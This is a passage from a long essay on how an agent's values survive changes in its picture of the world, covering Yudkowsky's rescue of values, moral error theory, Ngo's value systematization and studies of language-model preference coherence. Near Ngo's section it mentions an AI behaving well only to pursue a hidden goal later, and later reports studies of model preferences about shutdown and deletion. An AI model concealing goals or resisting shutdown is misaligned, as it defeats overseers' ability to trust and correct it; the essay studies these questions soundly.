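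Wentworth and Lorell proved what follows if minds use natural latents, but not that minds will use them. They think many minds will, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how two parts of the world are connected, and a mind with limited capacity has a reason to keep small summaries. They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A baby who needed examples to rule out every other possible meaning would need vastly more, so it must have a short list of likely meanings before it hears the word.

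*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise observes that people on different continents form recognisably similar concepts without coordinating. It adds that concepts split, merge and change names as people find better explanations, so their boundaries are not fixed.

Artificial neural networks offer a more measurable test. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learned from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges there is no consensus about what the networks converge to.

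Part of that evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the two representations are unrelated. Wider networks resemble each other more by chance. Depth also raises scores because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, measured the remaining similarity, and counted only similarity above that level.

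They then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. On a measure that checks only whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models better on which items are close together, but not on how close they are.

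*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. For each model, the researchers joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted how many links two models had in common. This overlap also tended to grow with capability after the correction. When they required link lengths to match closely, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

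The difference between neighbours and distances could matter for values. If two networks both place pain next to distress, a goal that refers to "pain and whatever is most like it" might mean much the same in both. But a goal that covers everything within a certain distance of pain could include itching in one network and exclude it in the other.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reached a more sceptical conclusion. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained models scored only 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. The comparison uses the kind of overall measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the high score for untrained models may be partly an artefact. Even so, the result shows that a high score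 on this measure is poor evidence of a shared understanding of the world.

The objection about shared data is harder to answer with a better measure. The networks in these studies learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and people mostly photograph and describe things of roughly human size, such as dogs and cars. Two networks that learn about dogs from this material may agree because dogs are a natural category, or because both have learned the human habit of treating them as one. A network that learned only from simulations of protein folding or the movements of galaxies might have no concept of a dog.

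This objection counts heavily against the idea that any intelligent mind would share human concepts. It matters less for a single agent that changes its model, because the agent has largely the same data before and after the change, and its concepts can stay similar for that reason alone. The risk for that agent comes from new kinds of data. Physicists gave up classical atoms because spectroscopes and radiation detectors showed them things at a scale where nobody had looked before. Temperature survived because both theories still had to predict thermometer readings. A concept that an agent has applied only to familiar material has no such protection, much as Jha and colleagues' translator became unreliable on unfamiliar texts.

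## Warmth without caloric and goodness without God

An agent can translate a concept perfectly into a new theory and still be unsure whether to keep caring about it. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (2016). He imagined people who want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves, as most of us want our friends to be happy, not just to believe that they are. These people then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but picturing moving particles, however fast, doesn't make them feel warm.

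Someone who enjoys hot baths and learns that caloric doesn't exist might conclude that heat doesn't exist either, and that the warmth they feel in hot water is an illusion. Or they might conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, so a hot bath still contains exactly what they wanted. Yudkowsky called the second response "rescuing the utility function". He thought that when something we value turns out to consist of certain parts, we should by default value those parts as we valued the whole.

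He modelled this on the scientific rule that a new theory has to account for the old observations. Astronomers who put the sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Likewise, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is.

### What physicists can show about warmth

"There is no such thing as heat" combines the claim that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe with the claim that only basic ingredients are worth caring about. Physicists have shown the first, but no experiment could show the second, and Yudkowsky thought people should reject it. Nobody had any reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the picture of the world that people are born with, so anyone who insisted on a match was bound to be disappointed.

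The missing feeling doesn't count against rescue either, any more than failing to love a cloud of atoms shows that people don't matter. Yudkowsky suggested that people who can't rewire their emotions should make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles. Whether this feels like self-deception depends on how well they understand the connection. Anyone can see that a sock is woven threads, and with a little physics, one can picture fast molecules shaking an ice cube apart. It is much harder to picture how firing neurons could add up to happiness, so feeling the same about both may seem like pretending. He argued that the rule still applies to happiness. Perhaps it does, but it gives much less guidance there, since nobody knows which patterns of neurons constitute happiness.

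Even warmth is easy to mistranslate. An iceberg contains far more disordered motion than a cup of hot tea because it has many more particles. An agent that redefined its love of warmth as a desire for as much disordered motion as possible would prefer the iceberg. Checking the new definition against old cases exposes the mistake, since people who valued warmth already preferred the tea.

In a harder case, Yudkowsky imagined people who had always valued the heat of chillies and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. Chillies stimulate heat-detecting nerves without warming anything. After learning this, these people could value the two kinds of heat separately, or decide that only the fireplace's heat matters to them.

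### Three agents

Yudkowsky compared three agents that have learned that heat is disordered motion. The confused agent still feels drawn to warmth, can't reconcile that feeling with the physics, and wants to resolve the conflict. The indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The rescued agent feels about disordered motion the way people used to feel about warmth.

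The indifferent and rescued agents are both reflectively consistent, meaning that neither wants to change its values when it examines them. Yudkowsky admitted that the confused agent therefore can't choose which of them to become just by wanting to be coherent. Neither agent could persuade the other. Arguments for valuing warmth would strike the indifferent agent much as arguments for valuing paperclips strike us. Perhaps no principle can settle the choice, as Wei Dai, another writer on ontological crises, has suspected. Either way, an agent's approval of its values after a change is poor evidence that it has kept its original ones.

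Yudkowsky appealed instead to the confused agent's intuitions, arguing that it doesn't seem sensible to end up with a utility function that assigns zero to everything. This is persuasive when every value is at stake, as when someone concludes that nothing made of atoms can matter. It is less persuasive when only one value is at stake, since an agent that stopped caring about warmth could still care about its friends.

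He also noticed that his advice was circular, because he was telling people they should rescue their values when the concept of "should" may itself need rescuing. Many people feel that rightness is a basic property of the universe that would motivate any intelligent being who knew about it, and Yudkowsky thought this was too much to expect of the universe. He replied that people can start with their vague sense of "should", use it to work out a clearer one, and find that the clearer one supports the same advice. This shows that the advice is consistent, though he said the same was true of indifference.

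People have some protection against choosing badly because they can't edit their own emotions. Someone whom a philosopher has persuaded not to care about warmth still enjoys a warm room, and may start caring again as a result. A digital mind could delete that enjoyment immediately, and would then have no way to recover it unless someone had kept an earlier copy.

One way to reduce the confusion is to imagine having known the facts since childhood, without anyone suggesting they were a reason to panic. A child who always knew that heat was moving particles would presumably still grow up liking warm rooms. This is close to asking whether an agent would reach the same values if it had learned things in a different order. The test works well for heat, where the answer seems obvious, but it is less decisive for moral responsibility, another of Yudkowsky's examples. Children who grew up thinking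 of every choice as the result of earlier causes might still blame people, or they might blame them less.

### Caloric fluid and divine command

In these examples, people value warmth because of how it feels. People can also value something because of a theory, which may turn out to be false. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists believed that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. Suppose people had come to believe that caloric was what made warm things good. According to Yudkowsky, they would have three options once scientists found that there was no such fluid. They could give up on warmth, look for the closest thing to caloric, which he suggested might be electricity, or set the theory aside and attach their original feelings about warmth to moving particles.

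Electricity is plainly the wrong substitute for caloric, since people who chose it would value charged batteries and feel nothing about a hot bath. But an agent that searched its new model for something with a similar structure might well choose electricity, because it also flows between objects and can be stored.

Yudkowsky's real example was divine command theory, which holds that what is good is whatever God wants. A believer who loses faith could despair at the gap God has left. They could look for the nearest thing to God, perhaps a revered leader, and obey that instead. Or they could go back to the feelings the theory had organised, such as sympathy for people in pain, and work out what follows from them in a world without God. An agent that fully adopted any of these responses would be reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky expected a confused person to find the third most appealing, because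 it stretches their original feelings less than obeying a substitute for God stretches the theory.

This suggests testing any translation for factual errors carried over from the old model. The agent lists the beliefs that led it to a value and checks each against its new model. If one is false, the agent returns to the values it held before it adopted that belief and reasons again from the facts as it now understands them. "Obey the nearest thing to God" fails because the only reason to obey anyone was that God existed.

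The agent needs a record of how it acquired its values, just as the warehouse sorter needed its supervisor's original labels. Few people have such a record. For example, someone who has prayed since the age of three can't easily tell which of their feelings came before their belief in God and which came from it.

Some values are also inborn, so their holders can't go back to a time before they had them. Yudkowsky imagined aliens born with a sense that right action means obeying an all-knowing Hive Queen. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they could accept commands from queens who know a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. He thought they would most likely ask the queen what to do.

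The test also depends on the agent's current beliefs being true. Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that heat was a kind of motion. A follower of Bacon who valued heat as motion and kept up with chemistry might have "corrected" this value in 1790 by attaching it to caloric. An agent that revises its values by going back to before an apparent error should therefore keep a record of the values it has discarded, in case the correction was wrong.

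### A belief in property

Some moral theories don't rest on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky described a woman called Alice who believes in private property. She has an ordinary sense of ownership and of deserving a reward for effort, and her libertarian parents told her true facts about how much worse East Germany did economically than West Germany. From this she has developed a theory that property can change owners only by consent. Then it strikes her that property consists of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. She wonders whether anyone can really own an atom.

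Alice could abandon the idea of ownership, rebuild her view from her feelings about effort and reward, or keep her theory and say that people own changing collections of atoms. The third response passes the test, because she didn't base her theory on the assumption that objects lacked atoms. It is also the least disruptive, since it leaves her view of theft and trade unchanged.

Passing the test doesn't show that her theory is a good one, because the test detects false premises but not missing ones. If her parents told her only the facts that favoured private property, every belief behind the theory could be true and the theory could still be one-sided.

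### Good values with mistaken origins

The test gives a more troubling result when a false belief has led to a value worth keeping. Yudkowsky observed that Christian theology seems to have played an important part in the growth of opposition to slavery. Many people came to oppose slavery because they believed God had created all human souls equal. A nonbeliever who had to give up every value with a religious history would have to give up opposition to slavery too.

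This case shows that we need to state the test more carefully. A false belief may have led someone to adopt a value that now has other support. A reader needs no theology to be moved by Olaudah Equiano's 1789 account of his own enslavement. We should therefore ask whether the value would survive without the false belief, as well as whether the belief came first. Opposition to slavery would easily survive, but a duty to obey God's representative on Earth would not.

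Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, described a source of moral change that does not depend on theology. When a society ignores the interests of some of its members, they may resist, which puts pressure on everyone else to take those interests into account. He did not think this guaranteed progress, since plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. But he proposed that if we can explain a moral intuition without mentioning any pressure of this kind, we have grounds to question it, however firmly we hold it. This test is particularly helpful with religious arguments, because abolitionists and defenders of slavery both quoted the Bible, so a rule that kept or discarded every value with religious origins would treat both sides' views the same way.

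The more careful version is easier to abuse. People are good at finding new reasons for conclusions they want to keep, and someone who has lost the religious basis for a taboo may quickly decide that it was always about hygiene. To answer honestly, they would have to imagine never having held the value and ask whether the new reason would have been enough to make them adopt it.

### Which moral theories to keep

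Yudkowsky raised these cases while considering how a superintelligent AI should work out what a person would want if they knew all the facts. The AI could keep the person's moral theories unless that required an enormous stretch. It could distrust any theory the person had reached by fragile reasoning. Or it could ignore theories and start again from feelings.

He gave several arguments for keeping theories. Alice would not feel helped by an adviser who threw out a principle she cherished when it contained no factual mistake. The results of a rescue should also look mostly familiar to the person whose values were rescued. Some of the values people prize most, such as the principle that all sapient beings have rights, are theories that no baby is born with. An AI that combined only raw feelings with true facts might arrive at something selfish and angry.

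He countered that people are very bad at constructing moral theories. Many of their theories are incoherent or evil, and people may adopt a principle mainly because it seems to favor their own side. An AI that tried to respect all of these theories might never reach a coherent result.

Nobody can calculate in advance which policy would turn out worse, so Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the results and choose between the policies, on the assumption that a bad result would horrify them. He then objected to his own suggestion that if the ancient Greeks had looked at our values, they might have recoiled at how little we think of a glorious death in battle and chosen the option we consider wrong.

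The objection is a good reason not to rely on first reactions. People may recoil from a refinement of their values as strongly as from the loss of them, because both look strange. But horror can still be useful if someone examines the reason for it. A Greek who missed the glory could explain what was good about it, and others could check whether the explanation relied on a false belief. The Greeks had also begun this argument among themselves. In the *Odyssey*, the ghost of Achilles, who chose a short and glorious life, says he would rather be a poor man's hired hand than rule over all the dead.

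### Why water survived chemistry and phlogiston did not

Scientists have also had to decide whether to rescue something or give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, an article on the view that beliefs and other familiar mental states may not exist, distinguishes two kinds of theory change. In a conservative change, scientists identify the old thing with something in the new theory, as they did with light and electromagnetic radiation. In a radical change, they conclude that the old thing never existed, as with the demons once blamed for schizophrenia, which resemble nothing doctors find in the brain when they explain the illness.

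Phlogiston is the usual example of a radical change. Georg Stahl and other chemists believed that anything burnable contained this substance and released it when it burned. They could point to any flame and say that phlogiston was escaping. Antoine Lavoisier then showed that burning things combine with oxygen from the air. Joyce (2001) argued in *The Myth of Morality* that Stahl could not have replied that he had been calling oxygen phlogiston all along, because the belief that burning things release phlogiston was "non-negotiable".

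Joyce explained the term with an imaginary foreign language. Its speakers use "schmogiston" to explain fire but deny that burnable things store or release it. We would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston", so the belief that burnable things store phlogiston, or the belief that they release it, must be essential to the concept. The belief that water is an element was not essential in this way. Almost everyone held it for centuries, but, as Finlay (2008) pointed out in *The Error in the Error Theory*, nobody thinks this made all talk of water before Lavoisier false. Even a mistake in the name itself can be harmless. Lavoisier formed "oxygen" from the Greek for "acid-maker" because he thought that all acids contained it. Hydrochloric acid contains none, but chemists kept the word and still believe that oxygen exists.

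This gives an agent a way to think about its own concepts, but not a procedure. Joyce acknowledged that it is hard to say when we would accept a translation. The philosopher David Lewis held that a thing exists if something comes close enough to fitting our beliefs about it, but Stephen Stich argued that no principled rule says how close is enough. If Stich is right, there may be no clear answer to whether a particular change of theory was conservative or radical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if we dropped every distinction that lacked an agreed theory, we would lose many useful ones, including the distinction between persons and other things. Even if some cases are difficult, "demon" clearly refers to nothing.

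W. V. O. Quine suggested that there was no real difference between saying that pain is a state of the body and saying that there are only bodily states and no pain. There may be no difference for a scientist making predictions. But an agent that wants to prevent pain will keep doing so if it accepts the first description, and will have nothing to prevent if it accepts the second and keeps its goal as written.

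An agent can also keep a value after learning that the term it used to state that value refers to nothing. Suppose a warehouse owner in 1770 bans candles near anything rich in phlogiston. Lavoisier later shows that phlogiston doesn't exist, so the rule as written allows candles everywhere. The owner can still serve the rule's purpose by keeping candles away from things that burn easily.

### Is wrongness like water or like phlogiston?

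Moral error theorists think that moral terms, like "phlogiston", refer to nothing. In their view, people who call an action wrong are trying to state a fact, but they always fail because nothing has the property of being wrong. Joyce compared our moral concepts with the Polynesian concept of *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness that involves pollution. It can pass from objects to people by touch, and people can remove it with a ritual, usually washing. A European explorer could not translate *tapu* as "morally forbidden" and simply disagree with Polynesians about which acts were forbidden, because the idea of pollution was central to it. Joyce thought it was equally central to our concept of wrongness that it gives everyone a reason to act, whatever they want, and he argued that there are no such reasons.

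Finlay agreed that there are no such reasons but denied that moral judgements depend on them. He imagined an ancient mariner who watches two ships, one at anchor and the other adrift, and says that the first has stayed still and the second has moved. The mariner may believe in absolute motion, which does not exist, but what he says is true because he uses "moved" for things that change position relative to their surroundings. Finlay argued that people likewise call an action wrong when it violates certain standards or frustrates certain ends, so their judgements can be true even if their theory of what they are doing is false.

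An error theorist could reply that believers in witches also applied their word by visible signs, such as a woman whose enemies fell ill. Finlay answered that those believers could easily imagine the signs without a witch, so the signs were only evidence of a witch rather than the meaning of the word. But he thought we can imagine a murderer who has no reason of his own to stop and still call the murders wrong. If so, a reason that binds everyone is not part of what "wrong" means. Joyce found it odd to ask whether one rationally ought to do what one morally ought to do. Their disagreement is largely about whether that question makes sense, and competent speakers seem to differ on this.

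Railton defended a reductive account, which identifies moral facts with more ordinary facts. He proposed that an action is right if it is rational from a point of view that counts the interests of everyone it affects. He called this a "reforming" definition because it does not preserve everything people have meant by "right", such as the idea that every rational being has a reason to be moral. A teacher had once told him that moral realism was the question of whether the universe cares what we do. Railton answered that if so, we should let moral realism go "with relief rather than sorrow". On his own account, moral values could depend on facts about people and what matters to them without the universe caring.

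*The tale of a moderate normative skeptic* makes a similar point against Joyce. It argues that because Joyce accepts some norms for how people should act, he could build something close to morality from them, which is a reason to revise the concept instead of declaring it empty. Joyce has since added other arguments. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, Jaquet (2025) lists three from Joyce's recent book and finds none of them persuasive. They appeal to a scientific view of the world, the unreliability of moral intuitions, and the claim that moral facts would require moral responsibility.

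The eliminativist, who would drop moral talk as chemists dropped phlogiston, still has a better case than Yudkowsky's picture of people wailing in despair suggests, because giving something up can be calm and correct. Daly and Liggins (2010), in *In Defence of Error Theory*, warned that an argument against one error theory must not also defend astrology, where an error theory is plainly right. The same warning applies to arguments for rescue. Someone who hated witches should drop the hatred and go back to whatever lay behind it, such as a wish to keep the village healthy, rather than hate the closest thing to a witch, which would be an unpopular woman. Error theorists need not abandon moral language either, and Joyce recommended keeping it as a useful fiction.

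Perhaps neither side is making a mistake. Daly and Liggins noted that more than one theory can strike the best balance between our existing beliefs and virtues such as simplicity. The subtitle of Joyce's own *Metaethical pluralism* suggests that moral naturalism, which finds moral facts among natural ones, and moral scepticism may both be permissible. Yudkowsky's admission about the rescued and indifferent agents was similar, but it concerned a choice between two sets of desires rather than two accounts of morality. Someone could accept Joyce's account, stop calling cruelty wrong, and still work as hard as before to prevent it.

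For some people, though, the loss is real under any account. A believer who was kind because God commanded it can still find reasons to be kind after losing their faith. But if a believer loved God and wanted above all to be close to him, no earlier feeling they could go back to would give them what they wanted. They are like someone who learns that a friend they have written to for years never existed. They may find other friends, but it would be wrong to tell them they still have the first one.

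## When a value about one gear becomes a value about its function

The believer who loved God lost a value after concluding that God did not exist. An agent's values can also change when everything it valued still exists, because it has found a neater way to describe what it wants. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described one way this happens in *Value systematization*, a post about how AI systems might come to have coherent goals. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to treat them as special cases of simpler, broader ones. A child who likes winning games may grow up to want large achievements of any kind. Someone who is bothered by a polluted river and a felled wood may come to see herself as an environmentalist.

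### Simplicity against conservatism

Ngo modelled the process on science. Physicists treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and they accept the broader theory because it is simple and fits the data. Values have no data to fit, so Ngo gave that role to the agent's existing values and goals. He called the wish to preserve them conservatism, which often conflicts with simplicity.

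His main example is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. Utilitarians start from roughly the same moral intuitions as other people and end up with a single value that explains why lying and theft are usually wrong. That value also gives answers where ordinary intuitions give none, but some of its answers are ones most people reject, for example that a surgeon should secretly kill one healthy patient if the organs would save five others. Ngo thought this was why utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

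A utilitarian who accepts the killing has overturned an old verdict on purpose, whereas Armstrong's natural refactorings have to match old verdicts at least roughly. Less dramatic changes can overturn verdicts too. Ngo observed that many Westerners now judge actions mainly by the harm they do, and are much less likely than other people to condemn harmless acts such as eating a dead person who had agreed to it. Judging by harm keeps everything people cared about if they once objected to this only because it spread disease or encouraged murder, but it loses one of their values if they thought the dead deserved respect.

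Scientists have good reason to prefer simple theories, since those that fit the data tend to predict new data well. The reason to prefer simple values is less clear. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested that people may instinctively carry the preference over from science, whether or not it makes sense for values. The commenter also proposed that people need short, explicit values to reason with, and that simple values are easier to display to a community that approves of them. If those are the reasons, people may be giving up things they care about for convenience or reputation.

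Ngo's better reason for systematizing values is that it settles cases the old values leave open. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone into its path to save the five. They also think it doesn't matter whether a person acts with a lever or with their hands, and they have no procedure for reconciling these views. Another commenter, who became Ngo's main critic, replied that people facing such a conflict still act, so we can describe them as scoring each option by every rule and choosing the highest total. Ngo answered that the total depends on the exact weight given to each rule. The rules hardly constrain those weights, because they conflict in only a small share of the cases they cover.

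Ngo is right about the weights, and Armstrong's sorter had the same freedom in weighing colour against shape. But his answer shows only that the agent has to add something to its values, and the simplest addition may not fit them best.

### Values that become narrower

Values can also become more specific, which Ngo called value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns as much reward there as valuing resources. If the value on money is also simpler for the AI to represent, the broader value may disappear. People's values can narrow in a similar way, as when someone sets out to do good in general and after some years cares mainly about one cause.

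Ngo expected the two processes to work together. If an agent merges nine of its ten values into one, the tenth will look disproportionately complicated by comparison, and dropping it would greatly simplify the agent's values.

The critic described a related process, in which an agent deletes a value that other values always outweigh. The example was a psychopath who would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public but always wants money and power more. Deleting the urge sounds like an improvement because it would save effort without changing any decision. The same reasoning would let a lawyer delete her wish to paint if she had preferred to work every day for thirty years, and nobody would notice until she retired. Checking that an agent would still make the same past decisions cannot detect this loss, because the deleted value never determined any of them.

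Pruning of this kind might also make an AI safer. Ngo considered an AI that behaves well only so it can pursue a hidden goal later. During training the hidden goal would rarely affect what the AI did, so it might be simpler for the AI to lose that goal and be motivated by human values directly.

### One gear in a large machine

The critic doubted that understanding a larger system has to change a value. Someone studying a huge machine might want one gear to turn once a minute. Later she works out what the gear does for the rest of the machine. The gear still obeys the same laws, so the critic saw no reason for her to want anything different.

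Ngo suggested several reasons why someone who values a particular gear might come to value its function instead. As the gear wears down, she has to decide what counts as the same gear. If she learns about relativity, she finds that the length of a minute depends on the observer. Or she may have always thought of it as "the gear that drives the piston", and then discover that a different gear does.

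The critic replied that new concepts of "gear" and "minute" belong to ontological crises, which are a separate subject, and that confusing two gears is an ordinary factual mistake. Someone who notices a wrong account number before sending money to a friend will send it to a different account, but the friendship will be the same as before.

Ngo then offered a case that involves no mistake. A person used to want one particular gear to turn, and that gear does drive the piston. Now she wants whichever gear drives the piston to turn, and she wouldn't mind if someone replaced hers with a copy. She has stopped caring about a physical property of the gear and started caring about its function.

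According to the critic, she has only learned what she valued all along. She had never needed to separate the gear from its function until someone mentioned a replacement. The critic models her as having a fixed value that she can't inspect, along with beliefs about what it is. Suppose, for illustration, that she starts out 80 percent sure that she values this particular gear and 20 percent sure that she values its function. She imagines the swap and feels no regret, which she considers nine times as likely if she values the function as if she values this particular gear. She should now be about 69 percent sure that she values the function.

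The calculation is sound if her value existed before she imagined the swap and her feelings reflected it. But imagining the swap may have changed what she cares about, in which case she would feel the same lack of regret. She can't tell which happened by imagining the swap again.

Ngo also gave a reason why she might need to change what she values. If the gear repairs itself, atoms constantly leave it and new ones arrive, so no sharp line separates this gear from another, while "the gear that drives the piston" may still have a clear and simple definition. Her value therefore needs restating, but she doesn't have to restate it in terms of function. She could instead care about whatever has an unbroken history connecting it to the original gear, which is roughly how people keep track of their own bodies. This definition is longer but closer to what she wanted.

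The critic accepted that systematization happens but objected that a preference for simplicity would have to outweigh the values it simplified, and that having no values at all would be simplest. Ngo limited his claim to agents that value simplicity, or that have an incomplete model of the world and want preferences that are well defined across many situations. He thought most agents strongly value simplicity, while the critic thought the preference was not especially strong even in humans.

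### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A different machine shows why this disagreement is hard to settle by observation. A maintenance robot has kept gear A turning for a year, believing that A drives the piston. It then finds a diagram showing that gear B drives the piston and the piston turns A. From then on, it looks after B. There are at least four possible explanations for the switch.

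- **It corrected a mistake.** The robot always knew that it wanted the driving gear to turn, and it had the wrong gear.
- **It learned what it valued.** The robot had never asked whether it cared about A or about the driving gear. When it asked, it found that it had cared about the driving gear.
- **Its value changed.** The robot cared about A itself. After reading the diagram, it adopted a simpler value about the driving gear.
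- **A means became an end.** The robot cared about A and looked after B only because B, through the piston, turns A. After some months it wanted B to turn for its own sake.

The critic described an agent that loves only two people, Alice and Bob, and works to improve the whole economy as a means of benefiting them. If the agent had a perfect model of the world, it would keep treating the economy as a means. Ngo agreed, and asked why people so often come to care about things like the economy for their own sake. The critic answered that people never stop learning values, so the process that gave them their first values keeps changing those values later. Ngo thought that people's need for better-defined values mattered more. He added that an agent might store a plan and forget to update it, which could look as though its values had changed.

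If the robot could read its own values, it could look up the answer. Otherwise, an engineer can restore a copy of the robot saved before it found the diagram and ask it which gear should turn if A turned out not to drive the piston. The engineer can also unhook B from the piston and watch what the current robot does.

| What happened | Answer from the earlier copy | The present robot, once B is unhooked |
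|---|---|---|
| It corrected a mistake | The driving gear, at once | Loses interest in B |
| It learned what it valued | The driving gear, after some thought | Loses interest in B |
| Its value changed | Gear A | Loses interest in B |
| A means became an end | Gear A | Keeps B turning |

Asking the present robot whether it approves of its conduct would not help, since it would say yes in all four cases.

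The earlier copy's answer is not always reliable either. A copy with a strong taste for simplicity might adopt the simpler value as soon as someone asks it to compare the two, and its answer would then seem to reveal a value it already had. The engineer could ask a hundred copies the question in different words. If half choose A, or if their answers depend on the wording, the robot probably had no definite value to discover. If they all choose the driving gear, the robot may have valued that gear already, or the copies may share the same taste for simplicity. Old records would be better evidence because nobody had raised the question when the robot made them. They might show, for example, whether the robot objected when someone replaced A for a day.

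A robot that keeps turning B might also be following an out-of-date plan. The engineer should therefore tell it that B no longer turns anything and give it time to reconsider. Psychologists run a similar test on rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They make the food unappealing and see whether the rats still press, and after long training some do. These rats may be pressing out of habit rather than because they have come to want the lever itself.

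### How coherent are language models' preferences?

Language models present the same difficulty in practice. They readily answer questions about what they value, but nobody knows how closely those answers match what guides their behaviour, so researchers also infer values from choices. In the studies below, researchers compared different models, or the same model before and after training. They never observed an ontological crisis, in which a model would give up the concepts it had used to state a value. The studies bear on the narrower questions of whether models have values stable enough to translate and whether a value learned in one setting carries over to another.

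The best-known study is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. Then they fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Every outcome x received an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y was

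P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns any number into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If they differ by exactly the square root in the denominator, it is 84 percent.

The larger the model, the better this formula predicted choices the researchers had left out of the fitting. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 percent. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

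Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower when the reversed preference was strong, which resembles Ngo's conservatism. The researchers noted that this result does not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

A coherent ranking is not evidence of systematization, though. An agent with 500 unrelated likes and dislikes could give each a number and never contradict itself. Some of the results on means and ends are slightly stronger evidence. In 20 small scenarios, larger models tended to score a situation by its likely outcomes, as if they valued it partly as a means. The pattern disappeared when the researchers fitted the scores using unrealistic probabilities, for instance that hard work makes promotion less likely. To find out whether a model values hard work only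 as a means, someone would have to convince it that hard work no longer led to anything else it valued, then ask again how much it valued hard work, as the engineer did by unhooking gear B.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options and counted these label-driven choices as indifference. The averaged choices were easier to predict, which supports their reading, but the coherence they measured is a property of the averages and not of single answers.

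Critics have asked whether the preferences extend beyond the original list. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the intensity of some of the same statements to produce 100 ladders. One ladder might run from a small fall in poverty to a large one. The models compared each rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model that values less poverty should favour a rung more strongly as the fall gets larger, and a utility function fitted to 80 percent of the pairs should predict the rest better than it would if the rungs were shuffled. The results cast doubt on whether models have coherent values. They also suggested that small models trained to imitate larger ones may be more coherent than the models they imitate, which complicates the claim that coherence grows with size.

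In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off that concern AI systems in particular, including shutdown, deletion and leisure time. Of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, only 5 showed meaningful coherence and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a model could rank kayaks and poverty rates consistently and still have no settled view about being switched off. Little human writing describes being switched off from the point of view of the one it happens to.

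How coherent models' preferences appear also depends on whether researchers ask for them or infer them from the models' choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that utilities inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent.

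An agent that tried to learn its programmers' values by asking a language model would have a similar problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus 10 dollars. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

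### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a stable ranking may have little effect on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the earlier procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. In one version, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked near the top, and in the other, one it had ranked near the bottom. Three other language models, which were not shown the sponsor's promise, judged which piece was better.

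In 8,400 comparisons, work for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50 percent. When the researchers urged the models to do their best, the resulting work won 76.8 percent of the time, so the models had room to improve.

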